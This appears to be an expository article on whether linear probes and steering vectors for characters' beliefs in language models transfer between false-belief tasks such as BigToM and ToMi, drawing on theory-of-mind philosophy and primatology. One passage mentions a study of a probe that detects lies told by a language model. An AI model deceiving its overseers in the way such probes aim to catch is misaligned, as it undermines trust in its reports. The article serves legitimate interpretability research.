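# Do belief probes and steering vectors transfer between tasks? A test for abstract belief representations in language models

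## False-belief tasks, probes and steering vectors

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Psychologists test for it with false-belief tasks, in which a character in a story misses a change in the world and the correct answer to a question depends on the character's outdated belief. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for it.

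Researchers now ask large language models the same kind of question in writing. Some also train a simple classifier to read off what the character believes from the numbers the model computes while it processes the story, or they shift those numbers to change the model's answer. They can test how general the model's handling of belief is by trying a classifier or shift from one set of stories on other stories, other kinds of question or other languages.

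### One story, two versions, four labels

In the stock example, a customer asks a barista, Noor, for oat milk, and she fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The two texts are otherwise identical.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) follow each version with one of two statements about the pitcher and give each statement two labels. The protagonist's label records whether the statement is true as far as Noor knows, and the oracle's label records whether it is true for an all-knowing reader.

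| Version | Statement | Protagonist (Noor) | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True belief (she sees the swap) | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| True belief (she sees the swap) | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| False belief (she does not see it) | The pitcher contains almond milk | false | true |
| False belief (she does not see it) | The pitcher contains oat milk | true | false |

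The pitcher holds almond milk in both versions, so the oracle's labels stay the same, but Noor's labels flip. Her labels match the oracle's in the true-belief version, so only the false-belief version can distinguish the two perspectives. A classifier that tracked only the real state of the world would get Noor's label right on every true-belief item and wrong on every false-belief item, for an overall accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

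### BigToM and ToMi

Noor comes from BigToM, the dataset behind most of the experiments on belief inside language models. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built it in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, using a template that follows a causal chain. The template has slots for the setting, what the character wants, what she first perceives, what she therefore believes, an event that changes the world, a sentence in which she notices the event, one in which she does not, and the action she would take in each case. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times. The researchers then made 25 variants of each story by including or omitting certain sentences, which produced 5,000 items.

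Another BigToM story illustrates the three question types that matter here. Mei, a pearl diver, spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that there is no pearl inside, and swims away.

- Forward Belief goes from perception to belief. The story states whether Mei noticed the octopus, and the question is whether she believes that the oyster contains a pearl.
- Forward Action goes from perception to action. The story is the same, but the question is what Mei will do: dive down for this oyster or search for another.
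- Backward Belief goes from action to belief. The story leaves out whether Mei noticed anything and reports instead that she dives down to collect the oyster. The question is again what she believes is in it.

Gandhi and colleagues write these as probabilities in a compressed notation. Spelled out, and on the assumption that what Mei perceives affects her action only by way of her belief $b$, Forward Belief asks for $P(b \mid \text{percept})$, and Forward Action asks for

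$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{percept}, \text{desire}) = \sum_b P(\text{action} \mid \text{desire}, b)\, P(b \mid \text{percept}).$$

Backward Belief runs the same chain in reverse, with the percept unknown:

$$P(b \mid \text{action}, \text{desire}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{desire}, b) \sum_{\text{percept}} P(b \mid \text{percept})\, P(\text{percept}).$$

The term $b$ appears in the formulas for all three question types. It is the answer in Forward Belief, an intermediate step in Forward Action, and a hidden cause in Backward Belief. This makes the three types a natural place to look for reuse of a single representation of $b$. However, a language model could answer all three without computing $b$ if it learned a separate mapping from text to answer for each type.

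The types also differ considerably in difficulty. When the story had no sentence revealing the character's initial belief, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly in 97% of cases for Forward Belief, 79% for Forward Action and 40% for Backward Belief. People also find Backward Belief hard, scoring 82% on its true-belief version and 72% on its false-belief version, which Gandhi and colleagues attributed to real uncertainty about whether the character has found out. They counted a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also answered the matching true-belief question correctly, because a model that failed to register the octopus would otherwise pass the false-belief question for the wrong reason.

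*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduces ToMi, an older and more mechanical dataset of generated stories about objects that move between containers. In one story, Carter and Abigail enter a porch, where there is a potato in a green suitcase. Abigail leaves for the hall, and Carter moves the potato to a green envelope. The first-order question is where Abigail will look for the potato. ToMi also includes second-order questions, which are about one character's belief about another's, such as where Carter thinks Abigail will look. Each story comes with six questions, two of which are controls about where the object is now and where it was at the start.

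Le and colleagues wrote ToMi because they found that a handful of rules could correctly answer every question in its predecessor, ToM-bAbi, without using the characters' names. For a question containing the word "look", for example, the rule was to check whether "exited" appears after the sentence that places the object and, if so, to return the last location before the last "exited". ToMi shuffles the order of events and adds irrelevant people and objects, and the same rules then got all six questions right for only 36.5% of stories. Classifiers on a model's internals can pick up regularities of this kind just as easily.

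Gandhi and colleagues object that ToMi covers only changes of location, requires the reader to track many people and places at once, and often leaves unclear who can see what. The BigToM story states outright that Noor did not see the swap, whereas the reader of the ToMi story has to infer from "exited the porch" that Abigail missed the move. A probe or steering vector that transfers from BigToM to ToMi therefore has to work with a different kind of evidence for the character's belief, as well as a different writing style.

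### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes vectors of numbers, called activations, for each token.

The model keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer reads this vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "pitcher" can carry something about oat milk. Feed-forward blocks transform the vector at a single position. Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 in total, and a stream of 8,192 numbers.

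Researchers therefore have to choose which activations to record. Zhu and colleagues use the output of individual attention heads. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, use the residual stream because it combines the outputs of the heads and the feed-forward blocks. Both teams give the model a story followed by a statement and record the activations at the last token, the first point at which the model has seen both in full. This requires access to the model's internals, and both teams used open models of the 2023 generation. Zhu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, while Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used Llama-2 and Pythia.

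### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. If $x$ is the activation vector, the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight per number in $x$, and $b$ (no relation to the belief above) is a constant. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1: a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the labels on one set of stories. The figure that counts is the accuracy on stories that the probe did not see in training. The language model itself stays as it was throughout.

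The weights $w$ also define a direction in activation space. Moving $x$ along $w$ raises the probe's estimate, while moving it at right angles to $w$ leaves the estimate unchanged. When the labels are about belief, this is a belief direction. It tracks something slightly abstract, because the label is "this statement is true as far as the protagonist knows". The direction is therefore not specific to milk, and the same $w$ can in principle be tried on Mei's oyster.

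Zhu and colleagues also train a probe with four outputs, one for each row of the table above. Most of their steering experiments use the direction for the output "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle", the combination that describes the oat-milk statement in the false-belief version.

### Steering vectors

Steering goes the other way, from a direction to the model's behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds a vector $v$ to the activations at some layer,

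$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \alpha v,$$

lets the remaining layers carry on from there, and checks whether the answer changes. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With too small a value nothing happens, and with too large a value the model starts to give answers in no usable format.

There are two common ways to get $v$. One is to take a probe's weights. This is what Zhu and colleagues do, at the 16 heads with the most accurate probes in Mistral-7B. The other needs no probe. Bortoletto and colleagues run the model on the same story $p$ with a completion $c^+$ that shows the wanted behaviour and with a completion $c^-$ that shows the opposite, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average over the $N$ stories of the dataset:

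$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum \left[ x(p, c^+) - x(p, c^-) \right].$$

The two methods can give quite different directions, even though both results are called a belief direction. A probe's weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary that best separates the two classes, while the average difference points from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. These directions can differ when the activations vary more in some directions than in others.

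### Decodable, used, shared

People discussing this work tend to conflate three claims: that information about belief can be decoded from the model's activations, that the model uses this information, and that the same representation serves several tasks.

Decoding is the easiest to establish, but a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small dataset by luck. When Bortoletto and colleagues retrain their probes on randomly shuffled labels, the probes fall to chance, so flexibility alone does not explain their success with the real labels. The Noor items provide another check. Noor's label matches the oracle's if she saw the swap and is the reverse if she did not, and no weighted sum of the oracle's label and whether she saw the swap produces that pattern. If a linear probe recovers Noor's label, the activations must therefore contain some nonlinear combination of what is true and what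 she saw.

Even so, the model may not use that combination, because the probe is trained separately, without the model's answers. In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues recovered the protagonist's label from one attention head about 78% of the time, yet the model answered only 33% of the false-belief questions in Forward Belief correctly. Adding the protagonist probe's direction did not help (30%), whereas adding the four-way probe's direction raised the score to 66%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a much stronger signal for the real state of the world masks the signal for the protagonist's belief.

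Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention, such as steering or activation patching. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) describes activation patching as replacing the residual vector at one layer and position with the vector from another run and recording how the answer changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between representation and use when it separates evidence on the representational level from evidence on the mechanistic level. If moving activations along a direction changes the answer, this shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model relies on it without the intervention.

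Belief can be decodable and in use in two tasks without the tasks sharing a representation of it. Suppose that a model had only two numbers in its activations, and that it recorded the protagonist's belief in the first number for Forward Belief questions and in the second for Forward Action questions. A probe trained on either task would be perfect on that task, and steering would work on each task with its own vector. But the Forward Belief probe, with weights $(1, 0)$, would be at chance on Forward Action, and its vector would do nothing there. Only a transfer test would reveal that the representations were separate. Conversely, belief could be decodable along the same direction in every task without any later layer using that direction.

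*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that nested beliefs, meaning beliefs about beliefs, reuse the slot for first-order beliefs. According to its title, the difference between belief and reality lies in the routing. If so, a single slot would hold a value such as "oat milk" whether that is what Noor thinks is in the pitcher or what is really there. A direction that picked up this slot might transfer widely between tasks without being specific to belief.

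The strong hypothesis is that the model has an abstract belief variable, a single internal state that represents what an agent believes, which many kinds of evidence can set and which the model uses to produce many kinds of answer. Theory-theory, the view that people understand minds using a theory-like body of knowledge about mental states and their causes, suggests looking for such a variable.

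## What theory-theory and its rivals predict about reuse

### Belief as a theoretical term

The term theory-theory goes back to the philosopher Adam Morton, who proposed in 1980 that our everyday understanding of psychology is a kind of theory, which we use to predict and explain what people do in terms of their beliefs, intentions, emotions and character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* gives a general version, in which acquiring a concept means learning a theory and applying the concept means reasoning with that theory, especially about causes. Alison Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Henry Wellman turned this into an account of child development, in which children form theories about minds and revise them in light of evidence, much as scientists do.

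Gopnik and Wellman (2012), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, separate the structure of an intuitive theory from its function and from how it changes. Structure matters most for transfer. They describe theories as coherent, abstract, causal representations of the world, which often include unobservable entities. Noor's belief about the pitcher is such an entity. An onlooker can see that she had her back turned during the swap and that she later serves the drink without checking it, but must infer the belief that connects the two.

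The prediction about reuse follows in four steps:

1. A theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. For belief, these are rough generalisations: people believe what they see and what others tell them, they act to get what they want in light of what they believe, and they are surprised when the world turns out differently.
2. The laws are general. They cover any person and any subject matter, so there is no separate law for baristas and another for pearl divers.
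3. The laws connect to each other only through the belief term. No law leads straight from what Mei saw to whether she dives, so anyone who predicts the dive with this theory has to work out a belief on the way.
4. A mind that reasons with the theory therefore needs one state that many kinds of evidence can set and that many kinds of answer can draw on. If a language model reasons this way, a direction that picks out the state in one task should also pick it out in others.

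Gopnik and Wellman ground their version in probabilistic causal models, and in such a model the third step becomes an equation. If perception affects action only by way of belief, then

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{percept}, b, \text{desire}) = P(\text{action} \mid b, \text{desire}).$$

Once $b$ is fixed, whether Mei saw the octopus open the oyster or heard about it from her brother should not affect the prediction of her action. This is a stronger claim than transfer. If researchers could hold the belief state in a model's activations constant, changing the sentence about what Mei noticed should not change the model's prediction.

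The fourth step is the weakest because a theory can describe which answers a system gives without describing how it reaches them. A language model with a separate mapping for each question type could give the same answers. Gopnik and Wellman's claim is about what children represent, so applying it to a language model is an additional hypothesis.

### Twenty links or nine

Primatologists met the same problem decades earlier, because a chimpanzee that reacts correctly to others might have a concept of their minds or just a good grasp of their behaviour. Whiten (2011) takes up this contrast in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, a chapter first printed in 1996. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, Whiten's answer is to regard the mind as an intervening variable, a single state between many observations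 and many responses.

The idea is appealing because it requires fewer links between evidence and responses. Suppose an observer has four kinds of evidence about Noor: whether she saw the swap, whether someone told her about it, what she says, and what she does. The observer must produce five kinds of response: report her belief, predict her next action, predict her words, predict whether she will be surprised, and decide whether to correct her. Connecting every kind of evidence directly to every kind of response takes $4 \times 5 = 20$ links. If all the evidence feeds into one variable and every response depends on that variable, $4 + 5 = 9$ links are enough.

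The variable also reduces the number of links that must be learned. Adding a sixth kind of response would take four new links in the direct arrangement but only one in the arrangement with the variable, and that one link would work immediately with all four kinds of evidence. Researchers use transfer tests to look for this behaviour.

But the saving depends on the number of tasks. The three BigToM question types need only three direct links (percept to belief report, percept to action, and action to belief report), while routing them through a shared variable takes four. A system that only had to master BigToM would therefore save no links by representing belief. Language models learn from text that contains far more kinds of evidence and response, so the saving could be large for them, but they also have billions of weights and therefore room for many redundant links. The possible saving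 is a reason to look for a shared variable, but it doesn't show that training produces one.

Behaviour alone can provide some evidence. Suppose a model gets 20% of Forward Belief questions wrong and 20% of Forward Action questions wrong. If the two rely on separate links whose errors are independent, the model should get both questions wrong for about $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of stories. If all the errors come from one faulty belief variable, it should get both wrong for 20%. But overlapping errors could also come from an earlier step unrelated to belief, such as how the model reads the sentence about the octopus.

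In a chapter on causal models of mindreading, Clatterbuck argues a related point about animals: criteria that balance a model's fit to the data against its complexity can explain why intervening variables are attractive, but do not provide a way to test for them. In a language model, researchers can look for the variable directly.

### The behaviour-reading reply

Finding a shared variable would not show what it represents. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees have intervening variables. A chimpanzee can group pursed lips and bristling hair under one category, a threat display, and expect a charge to follow. Povinelli and Vonk ask whether chimpanzees also represent anything mental, or only categories of behaviour. Andrews (2005) likewise thinks the real issue is whether some of the animal's categories are psychological.

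Their main example is an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, who put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room and hid food in one of two cups between them. The subordinate went for the food more often if the dominant had not watched the hiding. In another version, the experimenters swapped the dominant who had watched for one who had not. Povinelli and Vonk argue that the subordinate could have relied on a rule about behaviour, without knowing which dominant knew where the food was. The rule is that a dominant who was present and facing the food when it was hidden will probably go after it, and one who was absent probably will not.

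They add that an animal can infer what another animal sees only from cues such as which way it is facing, so it must already represent those cues. The mental variable would be an addition to a behavioural one that could produce the same behaviour by itself. They think more controls of this kind do not help, because each one gives the animal another behavioural cue.

Both camps appeal to simplicity. According to *Snipping or Editing?*, advocates of chimpanzee mindreading prefer one hypothesis that unifies many behaviours to a separate rule for each, while Povinelli and Vonk prefer to leave out a variable the explanation doesn't need. The two arguments apply to differently shaped diagrams. In a chain that runs from a cue to a behavioural category, then to a mental state, then to a response, one can remove the mental state and link the behavioural category directly to the response. Where a single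 variable connects four kinds of evidence with five kinds of response, removing it raises the number of links from nine to twenty. Counting links therefore favours a shared variable, but a behavioural variable would save as many links as a mental one.

In the language model experiments, the two versions of a BigToM story differ only in what the character notices, so a probe trained on Noor's label could detect what the pitcher held when Noor last looked instead of what she believes it holds. A probe for either variable would transfer from Forward Belief to Forward Action.

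Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything ...*, extend the sceptical case and note how little agreement there is on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state. Language models differ from chimpanzees because they are trained on many sentences containing "thinks" and "believes". The worry still applies to them, and a variable that tracks mental vocabulary becomes another candidate explanation.

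Povinelli and Vonk do suggest a test that avoids this problem, adapted from an idea by Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee wears a red bucket and a blue bucket over her head in turn, and learns that she can see through only the blue one. Later, she sees other people wearing the buckets for the first time, one person in each colour, and can beg for food from either. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has probably attributed seeing to that person, because she has never observed how others behave in such buckets. The test requires an arbitrary cue and no previous exposure to others' behaviour with it.

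A written version could stipulate that anyone who wears a certain ring cannot see milk, and then have Noor wear it during the swap. She is present and facing the pitcher, so a variable for "present and facing" would give the wrong answer, while a variable for belief would give the right one. The story would separate the two variables, but it is a looser test than the one with buckets because the model would be reasoning from a stipulation and not from its own experience.

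The behavioural description also becomes harder to maintain as the evidence varies. If a direction works when Noor sees the swap, when she hears it, when a coworker lies to her about it and when the reader has to infer her belief from her actions, then "what she last looked at" no longer fits. The description could be widened to "what she last looked at, heard, was told or acted on", but it is hard to say what these have in common other than belief. Wide transfer is much better evidence of a belief representation than transfer between two similar question types. Tasks with the same structure but no believer, such as stories about outdated photographs, help to rule out the remaining explanations that don't involve belief.

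### What the rivals predict

Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed, holds that we ordinarily predict other people without using a theory of belief. To predict what Noor will do, I imagine being in her position, reason from what she has seen, and attribute the result to her. My representation of her belief is then of the same type as my own beliefs, with some marker that keeps the two apart. A direction learned from plain questions about what is in the pitcher should therefore also track what Noor thinks is in it when the question is about Noor. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports a shared slot for belief and reality, which would fit this prediction well. It would not rule out theory-theory, because a theory of belief could take the same contents as input.

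Alan Leslie holds that the concept of belief comes from a specialised mechanism. Leslie (2000) rejects theory formation as the source of the concept, though he grants that the idea looks plausible at first, since it is hard to see how else a child could learn about abstract things. Meltzoff and Gopnik (2013), in *Learning about the mind from evidence*, describe the disagreement as one about development. On strong modular accounts, the essentials of how adults understand others are present from the start, whereas on Meltzoff and Gopnik's account children learn them from evidence.

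A language model starts with random weights, so the modular account's claim about innateness hardly applies. The rest of the account, a dedicated mechanism with a single output format, predicts wide transfer too. Leslie and his coworkers also proposed that people attribute true beliefs by default and need a separate selection process to override it. On that view, a model could represent Noor's belief correctly and still give the wrong answer, which is the pattern Zhu and colleagues found in Mistral-7B.

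Behaviour rules give the clearest contrast. In 2005 Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants who seem to understand false belief may just expect people to look for an object where they last saw it. This rule works for Sally and the marble but doesn't predict what Sally would say, whether she would be surprised, or what she would do if someone had lied to her. Each of these needs its own rule, so a direction that captures one rule should transfer to new stories of the same type and little further. The rules that Le and colleagues found for ToM-bAbi, which depended on the word "exited", are an extreme case.

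Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. One is slow and flexible and can handle beliefs of any kind. The other is fast and tracks something simpler called registration, which is roughly a relation between a person, an object and the place where the person last encountered it. Because registration relates a person to the object itself and not to a description of it, the fast system should fail in cases of mistaken identity. For example, Lois Lane thinks that Clark Kent is at his desk and that Superman is over the city. Since they are the same man, a single location can't capture both beliefs. If a language model had only the fast system, its belief direction should transfer across many stories about where things are but fail on stories about identity.

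Butterfill and Apperly regard registration as an intervening variable in Whiten's sense, and therefore as part of a theory of mind. A commentator in the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* replies with the behaviour-reading argument that an animal could track registration itself by using cues in behaviour and situation.

The table applies these views to a direction learned from stories like Noor's, paired with questions about what the character believes. The entries are extrapolations, because the views' defenders had people and animals in mind.

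| Target task | Theory-theory | Simulation | Dedicated module | Behaviour rules | Registration only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same question, new story | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| What the character will do | yes | yes | yes | unlikely | yes |
| What she believed, given what she did | yes | yes | yes | no | open |
| A character who believes a lie | yes | yes | yes | no | open |
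| A character who takes one person for two | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| What is really the case | open | yes | open | no | no |

Theory-theory, simulation and the modular account have the same entries in every row except the last. Successful transfer from belief questions to action questions would count against narrow behaviour rules but would not favour any of these three accounts over the others. The last row separates them only weakly. Gopnik has argued that people attribute beliefs to themselves with the same theory they use for others, so theory-theory also allows some sharing between self and other.

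Theory-theory and modularity differ more in how a belief variable should arise. Theory-theory predicts that it develops together with the laws that connect it to perception and action, and that correcting one law should change many kinds of answer. Researchers could look for this in checkpoints saved during training, or fine-tune a model on one kind of belief question and see whether its other answers change too. Testing a probe on a finished model cannot show how the variable developed.

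### Belief codes in the human brain

If humans have an abstract belief variable, recordings from the brain might show a belief code that generalises across stories. Most brain imaging shows where activity occurs, not what it encodes. The meta-analysis *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing* links the representation of others' beliefs to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus, the temporo-parietal junction and the anterolateral temporal cortex, with 26 experiments contributing to the cluster at the left temporo-parietal junction. Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, found that spontaneous belief tracking uses regions that are also active in explicit reasoning about minds, which fits a shared system better than two entirely separate systems. Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using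 Medial Frontal Cortex*, varied which information was private and which was shared, and traced the flexible use of private information to the medial frontal cortex. But a region can be active in every story while its neurons encode belief differently each time. Using single-neuron recordings, which test this more directly, Jamali and colleagues (2021) reported neurons in the human dorsomedial prefrontal cortex that encode other people's beliefs across widely varying scenarios and distinguish them from the person's own. This is evidence for a code that is reusable at least across scenarios. A full counterpart to the transfer test would fit a decoder to recordings from one kind of evidence and question, then apply it unchanged to recordings from another kind.

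### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

Philosophers have also asked what a state inside a language model must be like to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a state can meet to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the criteria for a model's own beliefs about the world, such as whether Paris is in France, so they need some adjustment for beliefs that a model attributes to characters.

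**Accuracy** means that what a probe decodes should be mostly true on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it. For Noor, it should match what the story implies she believes. This is easier to settle than many facts about the world, because the story's author controls what she sees. Harding, whose related criteria Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, also requires that a representation be able to be wrong. In Noor's case, it would be wrong if the model took her to believe something she does not, whether or not her own belief about the milk is true.

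To be coherent, decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations such as "A and B". Surviving rephrasing matters just as much for beliefs the model attributes to a character, but consistency matters less, because a character can hold contradictory beliefs, which a good reader should represent as contradictory.

**Uniformity** means that a decoding method developed in one domain, such as sentences about cities, should also work in others, such as sentences about numbers.

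Under the use criterion, the model should draw on the representation in a way that suits a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest altering the representation to see whether performance suffers, but they stress that this criterion is hard to test well without knowing the model's overall algorithm.

They argue that accuracy and coherence are not enough. In earlier work, they took probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on factual sentences and tested them on sentences containing "not". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Any set of well-settled facts has other properties that coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, and a probe may detect one of those instead. Similarly, a probe meant to detect what Noor believes could be detecting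 what Noor last looked at.

Uniformity is the criterion closest to a transfer test. It ranges from a single direction at a single layer that encodes truth for every sentence to no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to lie in between. As weak evidence against strong uniformity, they cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that in some cases the direction of truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities. If a model stores truth along the same line for two subjects but with the sign reversed, Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two decoding schemes.

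The transfer test requires more than this. Moving from cities to numbers changes the subject matter, while moving from Forward Belief to Backward Belief also changes the kind of evidence, and moving to Forward Action changes the kind of answer. A direction could be the same for baristas, pearl divers and carpenters and still fail to transfer when the question changes from what they believe to what they will do.

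Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is also more lenient than a simple transfer test in one respect. They call it a pragmatic requirement, meaning that it concerns whether the representation is useful to us as interpreters. If beliefs about simple sentences appeared at one layer and beliefs about complex sentences at a later one, and researchers had a theory that predicted which layer to use, the representation could still be highly uniform. This seems right, but it needs a limit, because otherwise a list with a separate direction for each task would also count as uniform. A reasonable limit is that the theory must specify where to look in a new task before researchers see any belief labels from it.

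### Four assumptions between theory and experiment

A standard transfer experiment takes a direction learned at one place in the model during one task and applies it at the corresponding place during another. This works only if the model represents the belief variable linearly, in the same layer, at the same word position and on the same scale in both tasks. Theory-theory requires none of this, because it is a claim about how knowledge is organised, not how it is stored.

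A belief is represented linearly if a weighted sum of activations can recover it. Suppose that two activations can each be $+1$ or $-1$, and that the protagonist believes a statement when the two have the same sign. Their product gives the answer, but no weighted sum does, because no straight line puts $(+1, +1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ on one side and $(+1, -1)$ and $(-1, +1)$ on the other. A probe for the content of beliefs could also fail if the model stored them as pointers to earlier words.

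The layer where a belief becomes available can differ between tasks because some questions take more steps. In Backward Belief, the model must infer the belief from the character's action, so the result may only be available several layers later than in Forward Belief, where the story explicitly describes what the character noticed. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark's truth probes worked better at later layers as sentences became more logically complex.

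The word position where a belief is represented can differ between tasks because attention lets a model retrieve information from earlier tokens as required. A model may store Noor's belief at her name, or at the sentence about the swap, and copy it to the last token only when the question is about her belief. A probe at the last token of an action question could then detect the predicted action but not the belief that produced it.

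Scale matters because a probe has a fixed threshold. Suppose true statements have a value of $+2$ along the belief direction in the source task and false ones have $-2$, so the probe puts its boundary at 0. In the target task, the values are $+5$ and $+1$. Every true statement still scores higher than every false one, but the probe labels them all true and gets 50% accuracy on a balanced set. A steering vector has a similar problem, since a shift that moves activations from one side to the other in one task may be too small in another.

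These assumptions make failure much less informative than success. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has an independent 70% chance of holding, and that a model with an abstract belief variable passes the transfer test if and only if they all hold. Its chance of passing is then $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$. Suppose also that a model with only narrow behaviour rules would pass by luck 5% of the time. A success would multiply the odds in favour of the abstract variable by $0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8$, but a failure would multiply the odds in favour of narrow rules by only $0.95 / 0.76 = 1.25$.

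Researchers can improve on this by checking assumptions separately. If they first established that the layer and word position were right for the target task, only linearity and scale would remain in doubt, and the chance of success given an abstract variable would rise to $0.7^2 = 0.49$. A failure would then favour narrow rules by a factor of about 1.9, and a success would favour the abstract variable by a factor of about 10. Neither result would shift the odds between theory-theory and simulation theory, because transfer of a shared variable would depend on the same four assumptions under either theory.

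## Choosing tasks and labels so that only belief is shared

A direction can transfer because of anything the source and target tasks share. If both tasks use the words "does not see" to show that a character missed a change, a direction that detects those words will transfer just as well as one that detects belief. Researchers therefore need two tasks that share the character's belief and as little else as possible.

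Psychologists apply a similar standard to single tasks. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) takes two criteria from Quesque and Rossetti: a theory-of-mind task must separate the character's mental state from the test-taker's own, and simpler processes must not be enough to pass it. BigToM's false-belief stories meet the first criterion because Noor's labels differ from the oracle's. A transfer test extends the second criterion to pairs of tasks, so no simpler process may work on both the source and target tasks. If a shortcut works only on the source task, the probe may learn it instead of belief, and transfer then fails even if the model has an abstract belief variable.

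### Six things to vary

The table lists six features of a task that researchers can change, the shortcut each change removes, and what the two tasks still share. Researchers can also change the language or replace text with video, which raises separate problems.

| What changes | Example | Shortcut it removes | What the tasks still share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story content | From baristas to pearl divers | Words for particular people and objects | The template and its stock phrases |
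| Narrative template | From BigToM to ToMi | Sentence order and stock phrases | A character who misses a change |
| Question type | From what Noor believes to what she will do | The wording of belief questions | The story, often word for word |
| Answer format | From judging one statement to listing characters | Option letters, option length, a bias towards "yes" | The story and the beliefs in it |
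| How the false belief arises | From a missed swap to a lie | "She missed a change" | A character who is wrong |
| Order of belief | From Noor's belief to the coworker's belief about it | Rules that follow only one character | Rules about who left when |

Changing only the story content gives the weakest test. *Rift* (2026) describes a linear probe that detects lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on statements about one of three subjects (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two. In all six transfers, the probe ranked every lie above every honest answer. But the lies all followed one template, and the paper leaves the stricter test across different formats of deception to future work. Perfect transfer from Noor's story to Mei's would have the same weakness.

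Moving from BigToM to ToMi changes the style, the evidence and the kind of statement all at once. The ToMi statements that Zhu and colleagues use are actions, such as "Look for the belt in the bathtub", so nothing in the prompt mentions belief. Success on ToMi is more impressive than success on Forward Action, which keeps the same story and changes only the statement, but a failure is harder to trace to one cause.

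A model can be marked wrong because of the answer format even when it seems to have the belief right. In one BigToM story, a chef named Juan has not noticed that a cat crushed his tomatoes. Mistral-7B chose the letter for "crushed and unsuitable" but wrote next to it that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect. Zhu and colleagues scored this as an error, and at least two other answers they print show the same mismatch between letter and text. A direction that made the model better at matching letters to answers would raise its score on such items without affecting its grasp of belief.

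Questions about higher-order beliefs are not always harder for models. On dialogue questions, *XToM* (2025) found that most models scored higher on second-order false-belief questions than on first-order ones, in several languages. We would expect the opposite if models worked out the second-order belief from the first-order one, so the result suggests that the second-order questions can be answered in an easier way.

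With two settings for each of the six features, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible tasks. Seven target tasks are enough for a first study. Six of them each change one feature of the source task, and the seventh changes all six features. The single-feature changes help show which feature causes a transfer failure, while successful transfer to the seventh target would provide the strongest evidence for an abstract belief representation.

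### The four classes in BigToM form a square

Even with well-chosen tasks, a probe can succeed without detecting belief if simpler facts about the story determine the labels, as they do in BigToM. The argument below is derived from how the labels work and is not a published finding.

Let $u = 1$ if the protagonist missed the change and $u = 0$ if she noticed it. Let $r = 1$ if the statement fits reality and $r = 0$ if it does not. The four combinations of story and statement are then:

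| Version | Statement | $u$ | $r$ | Oracle's label | Noor's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She sees the swap | Oat milk | 0 | 0 | false | false |
| She sees the swap | Almond milk | 0 | 1 | true | true |
| She does not see it | Oat milk | 1 | 0 | false | true |
| She does not see it | Almond milk | 1 | 1 | true | false |

The oracle's label is simply $r$. Noor's label is true exactly when $u$ and $r$ differ, a combination known as exclusive or, or XOR.

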